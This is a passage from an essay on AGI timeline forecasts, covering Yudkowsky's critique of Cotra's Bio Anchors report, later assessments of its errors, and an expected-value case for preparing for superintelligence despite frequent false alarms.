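Yudkowsky has himself used past false alarms as an argument. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine comparable to the human brain and when someone could afford it. Her median date was in the early 2050s. The following year, in the imaginary dialogue where he criticised Moravec, Yudkowsky presented Cotra's report as the latest in a line of attempts to predict the arrival of AGI from biology. He noted that it put AGI about thirty years away, as Platt had said such forecasts always do.

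He also argued that the predictions failed because the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these has a reliable graph. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He thought comparing computation was no better, because machines use it so differently from brains.

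He was right about the direction of the error. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges the forecast to have been about twenty years too late. Cotra had expected the computing power effectively available for training to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Most of the error came from her estimate of the yearly improvement in training methods. She had put it at about 30%, based mostly on one paper about image recognition, but it was closer to 200%. She had said she had studied this part of the model least. With the corrected figures, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030.

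Alexander concludes that the method was good but used one bad number. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that people who don't understand a process can't get reliable numbers by averaging guesses about it. One of Cotra's guesses used all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, more than 90% of which took place in nematode worms and has no bearing on how to build an AI. It also argues that AI progress sped up partly because companies began letting AI systems reason for longer before answering, a change Cotra's model did not include.

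Yudkowsky's own predictions about AI in the dialogue were only partly right. He expected researchers to find a quite different approach before the 2050s, and suspected that scaling up the language models of the time would stop helping at a scale not far beyond GPT-3's. But companies got much further by scaling up those models and adding new training methods. His forecast that AGI would come before Cotra's date looks good, but largely because of this progress, which he did not expect.

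The history of similar forecasts was also a poor guide here. In the mid-1980s, Moravec expected a machine with the brain's computing power to be affordable in 2020 or 2030. If AGI arrives by about 2030, "a few decades" will have been a good forecast for most of the time people have mocked it. A forecast can resemble past failures and still be about right, so suspicion of an old method should rest on whether it still has the same fault.

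### Preparing for something unlikely

Yudkowsky could not remember any fire alarm that had signaled a real fire, but he still left the building each time. Leaving takes a few minutes, while staying could be fatal, so leaving makes sense even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. The decision depends on the consequences of leaving or staying as well as the rate of false alarms.

Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if superintelligence arrived within ten years. It is worth paying for at any probability above 1%. Davidson's central figure of 2.6% is for AGI, a lower bar, but it would be enough even if superintelligence followed only half the time. A programme that cost $20 billion for the same benefit would need a probability above 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 might raise the probability that far, but another announcement would not.

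These sums assume that the programme would work, which is often the weakest part of the case. They also become unreliable at the extremes, because a large enough imagined disaster can justify any expense, even at a probability of one in a billion. Alexander admits that nobody has a good theory of where such reasoning should stop. But a few per cent within ten years is far higher than one in a billion, and people routinely insure their houses against smaller risks. Alexander objects equally to treating uncertainty as a reason to assume that everything will be fine.

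Preparation also takes time. Yudkowsky borrows Russell's example of astronomers learning that aliens will land in thirty years. Nobody would wait until the twenty-ninth year to think about it. If it takes ten years to learn how to control a superintelligence, the research has to start while the chance of needing it soon is still low. People who would rather wait should be able to say what they will start and when, but Yudkowsky suspects that most of them have no such schedule.

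False alarms do little harm to work of this kind, because it can continue at a steady pace whatever anyone announces. They do much more harm to someone who acts on each one. A person who stops saving for retirement because they expect superintelligence in five years will be poor if it doesn't come, and even a 53% probability that it will come leaves a 47% chance of that.
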